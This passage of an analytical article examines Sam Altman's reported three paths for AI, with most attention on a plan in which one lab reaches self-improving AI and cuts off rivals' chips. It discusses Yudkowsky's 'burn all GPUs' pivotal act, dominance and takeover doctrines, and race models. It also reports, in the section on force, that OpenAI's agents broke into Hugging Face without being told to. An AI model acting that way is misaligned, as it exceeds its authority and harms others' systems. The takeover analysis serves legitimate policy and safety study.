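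Companies can try to rebut a presumption of harm by showing that new competitors would soon appear, or that the merger would bring customers benefits they could get no other way. But American courts have been reluctant to consider the most important reason for this merger, that competition makes AI unsafe. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its rule against competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this, holding that the law does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable. The case was about an agreement between professionals, so it doesn't settle the law for mergers, but the labs would be making much the same argument.

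The administration could decide not to sue, but state attorneys general can also challenge mergers, and regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom would make their own decisions.

A shared research institution would face fewer antitrust obstacles than a full merger. Under a 1984 law that Congress extended in 1993, courts weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition. If the companies have notified the government, anyone who sues them successfully can generally recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple amount. These protections fall well short of an exemption. They also cover research and production much better than sales, so the Demis plan's supply of models to chosen countries could fall outside them.

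The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Labs could conceivably use it to share security information or agree on a pause, which would help with the antitrust problem Free Press Journal raised about Altman's September plan to slow down. The Act would be a strange way to authorise a permanent merger, because it is meant for companies that remain separate.

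For a full merger, the labs would probably want Congress to pass a specific antitrust exemption. Congress gave the insurance industry a broad one in 1945, but only where state law regulates the business. A law for AI might similarly let the labs combine in return for public control over prices, access and the pace of development. The government would then need inspectors who understood the merged lab's work well enough to challenge it, and nearly everyone qualified might already work there.

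## One company cutting off its rivals' chips

Altman admitted to his staff that an agency or a merger would require rivals and governments to agree on a great deal. His third path doesn't depend on any agreement. If the labs sign nothing, the race continues, and 新智元 presents the Eliezer plan as how it could end.

In this plan, one lab reaches recursive self-improvement first, becomes overwhelmingly rich, and then cuts off everyone else's computing power. Each step depends on the one before, so the whole plan is less likely to succeed than any single step. If each step had an even chance, the plan would have a one in eight chance of succeeding.

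*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, had already described a "dominance doctrine" with similar steps before the talk. AI takes over most AI research, and the leader's advantage starts to reinforce itself. The leader then gains a "decisive strategic advantage" and can stop all other AI programmes by threat or by force. But the leader in this doctrine is usually a state, and much of its advantage is military, whereas Altman's leader is a rich company that would have to get the same result mainly by buying things.

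### Where "burn all GPUs" comes from

Yudkowsky's June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* lists reasons he expects powerful AI to kill everyone. One is that the first developer can't solve the problem just by being careful. GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be too. If all the big developers held back together, they would only gain time, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

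He concluded that a careful first developer would need to carry out a "pivotal act", a very large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example was "burn all GPUs", using microscopic machines to find and destroy the chips. He called this a "mild overestimate" of the power required. Every pivotal act he knew of was too extreme for public debate, so he picked one he could honestly say he didn't advocate.

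Yudkowsky uses the example to test proposals for controlling AI, asking whether they would work on a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. A very limited AI might be safe, but it wouldn't stop a less careful developer from building a dangerous one six months later. An AI strong enough to stop that developer would be strong enough to kill everyone if its goals were wrong. Its makers couldn't practise first, because people would notice a failed attempt to burn all GPUs. In his view, no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe.

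The example therefore comes from an argument that powerful AI is extremely hard to control. Altman's version largely leaves that problem out. The winning company's AI apparently does what the company wants, and the danger is what the company wants. Amadori and colleagues treat these as two separate schools of thought. Both expect very fast progress, but people in the dominance school think the winner will stay in control of its AI, while those in the "extinction doctrine" think nobody will. The paper cites Yudkowsky's estimate that the risk of extinction from losing control is more than 95 percent. It is odd to name the plan after him, since it works only if the winner can control its AI, and he is best known for arguing that this is very unlikely.

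| | "Burn all GPUs" | Altman's "Eliezer plan" | Yudkowsky's current proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The first developer of a powerful AI it can control | The first company with self-improving AI | Governments, by treaty |
| Means | Microscopic machines | Economic power | Chip tracking and law, with force as a last resort |
| Purpose | Prevent a catastrophic AI | Not reported in detail | Prevent superintelligence |
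| Who could go on building frontier AI | Nobody without the first developer's consent | The winning company | Nobody |
| Does the person describing it support it? | No | No | Yes |

### Objections to pivotal acts

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, criticised the idea in a post about "pivotal act" intentions in April 2022, two months before Yudkowsky's essay. He worried that such a plan could do harm long before anyone carried it out. A lab that intends to shut down everyone else's AI gives everyone else a reason to fear it. Competitors would hurry and be less willing to cooperate on safety. The lab's own staff would also have to trust colleagues who were preparing to impose their will on the rest of the world.

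Critch accepted that the world might need strong controls on AI hardware, but he wanted institutions with a public mandate to impose them. Those institutions could also prepare for emergencies, such as an AI leaking onto the internet. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded impossible in real life. He dared Critch to start with something much simpler, a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them.

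Events since then give each of them some support. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in US government funding for dangerous research of this kind, which shows that a government can act against a risky technology without waiting for a disaster that everyone agrees it caused. But the order covered only that funding and fell far short of a worldwide ban.

Other critics doubted that a lab could get away with a pivotal act. Once it used its AI against other people's property, the nearest government would probably seize the AI and put it to other uses. A lab could try something milder, such as persuading the public that AI is dangerous, but Yudkowsky had already dismissed such measures as too weak to stop the next developer. A lab that destroyed the chips would also have to stop factories from making more, which would mean policing the world's computers for as long as the danger lasted.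 A private company probably couldn't do this without becoming something like a world government.

A milder version of the same reasoning is common in the industry. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, discusses a "plan C" that Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2040*, wants to keep open. Under plan C, labs that care about safety race ahead, build very powerful AI with as much lead time as possible, use that time to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. The plan doesn't involve destroying anyone's GPUs. Buterin objects that it is functionally the same as openly trying to dominate the world with AI, since both plans depend on the people in front being the good guys.

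He is right that a lab following either plan would go faster. But the plans differ a good deal once the lab is ahead, because under plan C the other developers keep their chips and may still catch up. A lab could also start with plan C and change its mind. If it had used up its whole lead on safety work and saw a careless rival about to overtake it, it would have a strong reason to cut off that rival's chips.

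虎嗅网 asks who could supervise a company that decides whether others may continue their research, even if it says it is acting for safety. Altman's stated dislike of the third path rests on much the same worry. Ten days after The Information's article, he gave an interview titled *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). In it he admitted that the AI industry had not done a great job of explaining why the technology is worth its risks, and described people's fear of having no control over their own future.

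### What Yudkowsky proposes now

Yudkowsky wants governments to stop everyone, including the most careful lab. In a March 2023 Time article, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Governments would track every GPU sold and, if necessary, destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares suggested nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. The draft treaty from their institute, MIRI, puts this kind of proposal into legal text.

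So he accepts that someone may have to destroy chips by force, but his halt differs from Altman's third path in who decides and who benefits. Governments would announce the rules in advance and apply them to everyone, and no company would keep a superintelligence for itself. This also fits his 2022 essay, where he wrote that an agreement among powerful developers only buys time unless hardware and software progress stop too. MIRI's draft would restrict both. But the political difficulty he raised against Critch also applies to his own proposal, because a worldwide halt would be much harder to achieve than a ban on gain-of-function research.

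In September, a month before the talk, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a review of the year since the book came out. They gave much of their attention to the summer's breaches, which makes it clear that their main worry is the AI itself getting out of control, whichever company owns it. Yudkowsky is not known to have responded to Altman's use of his name.

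### How far AI already speeds up AI research

The first step in Altman's scenario has the most evidence behind it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff from the nonprofit evaluator METR worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up research there. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work.

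METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the lower figure understates its progress. METR said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it.

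METR also estimated, very tentatively, that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen to only about 1.2 without AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, unlike deciding which research idea deserves a month of a large data centre's time.

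Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If reading about Anthropic's methods would speed up its competitors, then part of its lead consists of ideas that could leak or that someone else could rediscover, which makes the lead less secure than the third path requires.

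Anthropic's account had been more cautious. In a public report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2, although its central estimate was slightly lower. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the public wording gave readers the false impression that the speed-up was clearly below 2.

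That line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this more on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models than on anything it had observed in current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and doesn't show that self-improving AI had arrived.

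AI can double the speed of a company's research just by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the best ideas, but that might not be enough for the third path. Suppose researchers spend half their time on work that AI can speed up and half on work that it can't. If AI does its half eight times as fast, a 16-week project takes 8 + 1 = 9 weeks. Even if AI does its half instantly, the project takes 8 weeks, so research can't move more than twice as fast until AI learns to do some of the other half. The limit then rises, and if AI can do all of the work, only computing power and the length of experiments limit the speed.

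The evidence supports a large speed-up at Anthropic, and probably one that will grow. It doesn't yet show runaway progress, in which every generation of AI arrives much sooner than the last, and it doesn't show that only one lab will get there. OpenAI is also trying to build an automated AI researcher, which, as 新智元 notes, is the first step on the path Altman called terrible.

### From faster research to overwhelming wealth

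A lab with better AI becomes much richer than everyone else only if it can sell the AI, or what the AI makes, for well above its costs. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been multiplying by three or four each year and Anthropic's by about ten. More revenue pays for more computing power, which helps build the next model.

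If two companies started with equal revenue, and one grew 3.5 times a year and the other 10 times, the faster one would have almost three times the other's revenue after one year and eight times after two. That looks like the beginning of Altman's second link, but such growth would very soon be limited by the size of the economy. At the faster rate, a company that started with $50 billion a year would reach $5 trillion after two years, about a sixth of everything the United States produces in a year. Self-improving AI might conceivably make the economy itself grow much faster, but factories, hospitals and government offices would have to change how they work, and they rarely do that in a few months.

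Competition also limits how much of AI's value a lab can keep. Todd expects fierce competition from open-source models to keep prices below what the technology is worth to customers. A leader can't charge much for a model that is only slightly better than the free ones, but it could charge almost what a job is worth if no other model can do it. The size of the technical lead therefore matters more than the leader's speed alone.

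Another obstacle is that the leader has to let customers use its AI to get rich, and some of them could train their own models on its answers. The leader could instead keep its best system private and use it to run its own businesses, such as a drug company or an investment fund. That would protect the technology but take longer, because the leader would have to learn those businesses and satisfy their regulators.

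A leader might not need to touch its rivals' chips if it could stop them from raising money. Altman once considered something a little like this. In October 2022 he emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model that people could run on their own computers, before the start-up Stability or someone else did. He wrote that this discourages others from releasing similar models and "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) published the email after it came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Companies often try to hinder new competitors, and giving away a model is much less drastic than destroying GPUs. OpenAI didn't release such a language model until 2025, and competitors raised plenty of money in the meantime.

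This method would work best against start-ups, which depend on investors to pay for computing power. It would do little to Google or Meta, which can pay for AI from their advertising income, or to a Chinese lab that its government considers essential.

### Could one company buy up the chips?

The last step is the weakest. The accounts of the talk don't specify how one company would cut off its rivals' chips, but buying the chips is the obvious peaceful method.

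Most of the world's AI chips belong to large technology companies that have no reason to sell them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H100s, and that Google probably had the most because it designs its own chips (TPUs). The amounts are badly out of date, but the pattern of ownership matters. OpenAI rents much of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and others, while Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, which are also among its investors. A lab that tried to cut off Google's chips could be renting computing power from Google. If any company could follow the third path, it would more likely be one that owns its chips. Today the cloud companies, which the labs rent from, are better placed than the labs to cut off a rival.

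The leader could leave existing chips alone and outbid everyone for new ones. Nvidia had revenue of about $216 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. Buying the same amount at double the price would cost more than $430 billion, not including Google's and Amazon's own chips. OpenAI was trying to raise about $30 billion when Altman gave his talk. A company that had become many times richer through self-improving AI might be able to afford this, so the price is a serious obstacle only for now.

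Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that continues, manufacturers will sell roughly as much computing power in the next nine months as they have sold so far. The leader would have to keep buying at that rate for as long as it wanted to shut others out.

But a shortage could hurt its rivals quickly. Suppose a lab has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power and can't buy any more. If the total doubles every nine months, the lab's share will fall to 2.5 percent after 18 months. The lab would still make progress, because the compute needed for a given capability falls by about two thirds a year, by an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. After those 18 months, its old chips could do about five times as much useful training. Cutting off new chips could therefore win a commercial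 race without preventing others from building superintelligence later. Yudkowsky's pivotal act has to prevent that, so the purchase wouldn't qualify as one.

Attempts to corner a market also provoke a reaction. In 1979 and 1980, the Hunt brothers of Texas bought so much silver that its price rose from about $6 to nearly $50 an ounce. People melted down their cutlery to sell it, the exchanges restricted further buying, and the price collapsed. Chips would be easier to corner in one respect, because people don't have spare ones at home to sell and a new factory takes years to build. Manufacturers would still expand in response to the high price, and the people who make the rules could change them much faster than anyone could build a factory.

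Chipmakers have their own reason to refuse. Nvidia would make a lot of money from a single desperate buyer, but once its other customers had gone, that buyer could dictate the price. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, would face the same risk. Labs are also looking for more suppliers. The Information reported that Anthropic was discussing a custom AI chip with Samsung, which has its own factories.

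A large buyer can squeeze a market without planning to harm its rivals. In October 2025, OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix to supply its data centres. The agreements aimed for up to 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month, around 40 percent of world output by some estimates. An outsider would struggle to tell an order like this from the start of Altman's third path, because a lab that wants to grow as fast as possible and a lab that wants to cut off its rivals both buy as many chips as they can.

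American antitrust law might help less than one would expect. In 2007 the Supreme Court considered a claim that Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, had overpaid for logs to put a competing sawmill out of business. The Court ruled that the competitor had to show that the high bids made Weyerhaeuser sell its own products below cost, and that Weyerhaeuser was likely to recover the losses afterwards. A lab made rich by self-improving AI could outbid everyone for chips and still sell its services at a profit, so a rival's claim might fail this test. Long exclusive contracts with suppliers would be easier to challenge, and governments could bring their own cases. But court cases would take years, and the race might be over within a year.

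Governments could act without waiting for a court. The Defense Production Act allows the US president to make companies put defence orders first, which could send chips to a rival lab or to the government itself. Washington can also threaten the labs directly. According to a headline in The Information, the Pentagon official Emil Michael vowed to use export controls if AI companies did not cooperate with the government. A company about to control everyone's computing power would look like a threat to any government that didn't control the company. Its own government would most likely take it over or make it a partner, and the third path would then turn into the dominance doctrine, with a state in the lead.

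China is the best evidence that cutting off chips is hard. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China by law since October 2022, with help from allies that make chipmaking equipment. The restrictions have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China. But smugglers have still brought in large numbers of chips, Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories make, and developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot keep releasing strong models. If the US government could not stop these developers in four years, a private company buying up chips probably couldn't either. Beijing would be very unlikely to let it buy the output of China's own factories.

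The remaining option is force. An AI good enough at hacking could damage other companies' data centres without buying anything, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Attacking every data centre would be a far larger undertaking and a serious crime in the United States, and China might treat it as an act of war. Altman reportedly spoke only of economic power. But without force, his third path would probably end with one very dominant company and several weaker ones that still had chips.

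### The name as a jab at Anthropic

According to 新智元, one person with knowledge of the matter told The Information that people inside OpenAI took the name "Eliezer plan" as a dig at Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has close ties to some of Anthropic's core figures. 龙 attributes this reading to some employees. The summary above that article says Altman himself hinted at a connection, but the article doesn't support that.

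Neither account names the core figures, but some links are public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, used to work at MIRI. Jaan Tallinn, an early backer of Anthropic, has also funded MIRI. Many people at Anthropic come from the AI safety research community that grew partly around Yudkowsky's writing.

These ties don't single out Anthropic. In February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. By that standard, a plan named after Yudkowsky could be a dig at any of the three labs. Yudkowsky also wants everyone, including Anthropic, to stop building frontier AI. The simpler explanation is that Altman named each plan after the person he associated with the idea, as he had just done with Hassabis.

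Still, the two companies' history makes a jab believable. 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), which retells an article by Kevin Roose in The Atlantic, describes how Dario Amodei and six colleagues announced their departure at an OpenAI staff meeting in December 2020. OpenAI immediately removed them from the call and shut off their accounts. The group had been planning its new company in a secret chat and called the negotiations with OpenAI "The Divorce". Amodei and Altman had disagreed about who should get access to powerful AI since 2017, when Amodei objected to an idea to have countries including the United States, China and Russia pay for priority.

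A 2024 essay by Amodei supports the jab better than Yudkowsky's acquaintances do. In it, he proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI by securing its own supply of chips and keeping them from its adversaries. Someone at OpenAI might well see a similarity between that and a plan to win by denying others computing power. But Amodei was writing about governments and their opponents, and did not propose that Anthropic cut off OpenAI. He also wanted the coalition to share the benefits with countries that joined it.

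Anthropic's recent positions fit the third path badly. In June 2026, it called for the option to pause AI development, a few days before OpenAI made a similar proposal, The Decoder reported. In September, Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down and named AI building the next generation of AI as his first concern. On 19 October, the day The Information's article appeared, Anthropic promised to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027 or explain why it had not. It had also sent lawmakers a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department halt the training or use of a model that could cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure at least 50 people. A company that expected to win outright would have little reason to give the government that power over itself, although a cynic could say that a leader may like rules that slow its rivals.

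The remaining evidence is one unnamed person's account of how some colleagues interpreted a nickname. The account may well be accurate about the mood at OpenAI, but it is very weak evidence of what Altman meant and no evidence that Anthropic plans to deprive anyone of chips. Anthropic is not known to have replied.

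## The one-year deadline and the pressure to keep racing

Altman told staff that OpenAI had to decide within a year which of the three paths to push for and avoid losing ground to competitors in the meantime, two demands that are hard to reconcile. In 虎嗅网's retelling, he said OpenAI could not give up its advantage over rivals such as Anthropic while waiting for everyone to agree on an agency or a merger. He had also complained, in this talk or an earlier one, that there were too few workable ways to put a speed limit on AI.

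A workable limit has to restrict something inspectors can measure and bind every lab at about the same time. A fixed limit on computing power allows more capable models each year as training gets more efficient, and nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be before training it. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed another option, limiting how much smarter than people AI can get (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

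Waiting periods are simpler. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei announced on the same day that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This would add about 8 percent to the time needed to build a new generation if that takes six months, and a third if AI cuts it to six weeks. The rule therefore has the most effect when progress is fastest, but it binds only Anthropic.

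### What the deadline covers

The one-year deadline falls in mid-October 2027, by which time OpenAI should know what it will lobby for. OpenAI could meet the deadline by choosing the agency and telling Washington, even if no government had agreed to anything. No account says Altman promised to stop training new models, announce the choice publicly or slow down if the chosen path fails. Because he set the deadline in a private meeting, OpenAI could miss it without explaining why.

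It may seem odd that Altman wants another year when he has been calling for an agency since 2023 and still seems to prefer one. The open questions are probably how strong an agency OpenAI would accept and what it would support if the US or Chinese government refused.

A year is short for a company and very short for governments. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it began work in July 1957. On that schedule, an agency that OpenAI started pushing for in October 2027 would open in 2031. OpenAI expects AI to do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, five months after the deadline. If both dates hold, the company will have automated much of its research long before the agency opens. That is a good argument for choosing sooner.

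### Why each lab keeps racing

A made-up example shows why a lab might race even if it would prefer that everyone slowed down. Two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3 points, because they share the market and have time to make their systems safe. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table gives one lab's points.

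| This lab's choice | The other lab slows | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |
| Race and pay a penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |

Without a penalty, each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the other lab slows, and 1 instead of 0 if the other lab races. Both labs therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither lab is reckless or greedy, and a sincere speech about safety doesn't change any of the scores in the table.

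An enforced penalty of 2 for racing makes slowing down the better choice whatever the other lab does. Slowing down now earns 3 instead of 2 if the other lab slows, and 0 instead of −1 if the other lab races. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if labs that raced were certain to receive it. If inspectors catch only some of the cheating, a penalty of 2 works when they catch more than half, and a penalty of 4 works when they catch more than a quarter.

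The penalty also has to apply to both labs. If only one of them faces it, that lab slows down and gets 0 while the other races and gets 4. American labs make this argument when they cite China as a reason to oppose strict national rules, and in this example they are right.

The example is harsher than reality in one respect, because real labs choose repeatedly and can react to each other. Suppose each lab slows down as long as the other does, and races forever once the other has raced. If there is an even chance of another round after each one, a lab that keeps slowing down can expect 6 points in total, while one that breaks the truce can expect 5, so the truce holds without an inspector. But this depends on each lab seeing what the other is doing and expecting the contest to continue. A lab that thinks its next model will improve itself and win outright doesn't expect another round, so the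 truce is most likely to break when a lab believes it is close to such a model, which is also when the truce matters most.

The example also assumes that racing alone is the best outcome for a lab. If a lone racer instead has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that leaves both labs with nothing, its average outcome falls from 4 to 2.8, below the 3 it would get by slowing down alongside its rival. A lab that trusts its rival to slow down will then slow down too, though it will still race if it expects the rival to race. Altman and Amodei both describe the danger as serious. If they mean it, their situation may be closer to this version, where a reliable way to check on each other could be enough for both to slow down, even without a penalty.

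### A model with more teams and different levels of knowledge

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice*, which the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published in 2013. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is also the chance that its AI is safe, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster.

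A team gets 1 point if it wins safely and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's score depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and both know that the leader's skill is 0.2 higher. If the leader chooses a care level of 0.5, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. To remove the follower's incentive to overtake it, the leader has to lower its care level to 0.2, which makes the risk of disaster 80 percent.

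With an enmity of 0.5, the follower minds losing less, so the leader can double its care to 0.4. This lowers the risk of disaster to 60 percent. To overtake the leader, the follower would have to cut its own care below 0.2 and could expect less than 0.2 points. If it lets the leader win, it expects half of 0.4, or 0.2 points.

More teams usually make a close race more likely, so the leader takes less care. The next table shows the model's results when enmity is 1 and each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and 1.

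| Number of teams | Average risk if no team knows any skill level, even its own | Average risk if all teams know every skill level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that risk rises when teams know their positions in the race. Teams that don't know take a moderate amount of care. Once they know, a leader with a comfortable lead can take more care, but teams in a close race take almost none, and on average the close races add more risk than the comfortable leads remove. The effect is larger when skill matters more. When skill levels run from 0 to 2, two teams that know nothing about their positions take full care and there is no risk, but with full knowledge the risk is about 42 percent.

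These percentages come from a model in which a team can always go faster by taking less care, and everyone knows exactly how dangerous that is. Real labs don't know very well whether less care would make them faster or how dangerous it would be, so the percentages are not forecasts. The directions of the effects are more useful than their sizes, and some of them bear on Altman's paths. A merger would reduce the number of teams. An agency that published precise measurements of every lab's progress might reveal that the race was close and encourage labs to cut corners. It could avoid this by keeping the scores confidential and reporting only whether each lab met the standards. The model doesn't include inspectors or penalties, so its results are not an argument against inspection itself.

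Labs could also reduce enmity without waiting for governments. If OpenAI expected Anthropic to share the benefits of winning, it would have less reason to cut corners to stay ahead, and vice versa. OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a careful rival that was about to succeed would have helped if anyone could have relied on it. Employees who think of Anthropic when they hear a plan to melt everyone's GPUs probably don't expect Anthropic to share much.

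### The competition for money

OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic for investors when Altman gave his talk. It had raised $122 billion in March at an $852 billion valuation, and by the end of September it was in early talks to raise at least $30 billion more at about $1.4 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*. Its sales were running at nearly $70 billion a year. 新智元 reports that investors thought OpenAI wanted to secure money that might otherwise go to Anthropic's stock market listing. OpenAI also accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue by counting the full price of contracts sold through cloud companies, and Anthropic replied that it followed normal accounting rules.

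OpenAI had sought up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but by 6 November it had raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The Chinese financial news site 金融界 gave the new target as $20 billion in *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026). Six days after the first closing, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited CNBC for the higher total of $15 billion, but on 2 December Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) still put the total at about $11 billion. Both totals are below the reduced target.

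Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is at least five times what OpenAI raised in its autumn round. The shares sold for $83, opened at $111.50 and were trading at around $95 that afternoon. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026) valued it at more than $1.3 trillion. Both figures were well below the $2 trillion that people had expected in October. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, although its revenue grew twelvefold that year.

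OpenAI had put off its own listing. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. By then Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In early November Brockman said that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The company may therefore be choosing its path while courting stock market investors.

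Altman explained the delay in OpenAI's public offering by saying he wanted the company to make some of the decisions ahead "without the pressure of being a newly public company", Dina reported. He had earlier told staff that progress on self-improving AI might be a good reason to stay private for a while, but that the need to pay for computing power could push the company to list sooner, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. A company losing ground to a competitor has other reasons to wait, but Altman's can still be sincere. It amounts to an admission that shareholders might affect how carefully OpenAI behaves in the race.

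虎嗅网 expects the same thing, since investors want growth and a lab that slows down alone has to explain why it isn't growing. But in the first test, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic said it was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Landymore reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. One delay by a company with $81 billion of new money doesn't settle much, but it shows that a newly listed lab can slow down a little.

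### Did slowing down cost OpenAI anything?

On 14 September, Altman said that putting more of the company's effort into safety would have a downside but would be worth it to keep people confident that US companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Within two weeks, OpenAI had stopped running its most capable models.

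A pause of this kind delays the next model and diverts expensive chips and researchers to other work. The delay was probably small compared with the gap between labs, since eleven days, the longest estimate of the pause, is about 6 percent of a six-month lead. OpenAI could also keep selling the models it had already released. Cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra may have hurt the company more, because customers who wanted a better model could buy one elsewhere.

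OpenAI's lower valuation isn't good evidence that investors punished it for being careful. Reuters attributed the drop to cooler sentiment toward AI companies in general. OpenAI's valuation was about 17 percent below the $1.5 trillion it had first wanted, while the expected valuation for Anthropic's listing fell further, by 25 percent, from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

### Safety or business pressure

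In a September interview with Fortune, Altman said OpenAI should not go ahead with any model without a credible case that people can control it, the same standard he gave the UN about a week later. The magazine summarized his position as being that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We will not put the world in harm's way to get there." A month later, he told staff that the company couldn't risk falling behind.

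The two statements can both be true. In the interview he described a minimum standard, and a company can meet it while still going as fast as it allows. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that he has also made it clear that "pacing" AI doesn't mean stopping. OpenAI's actions in the autumn give him some support, because it paused its models and canceled a release while it was trying to raise money.

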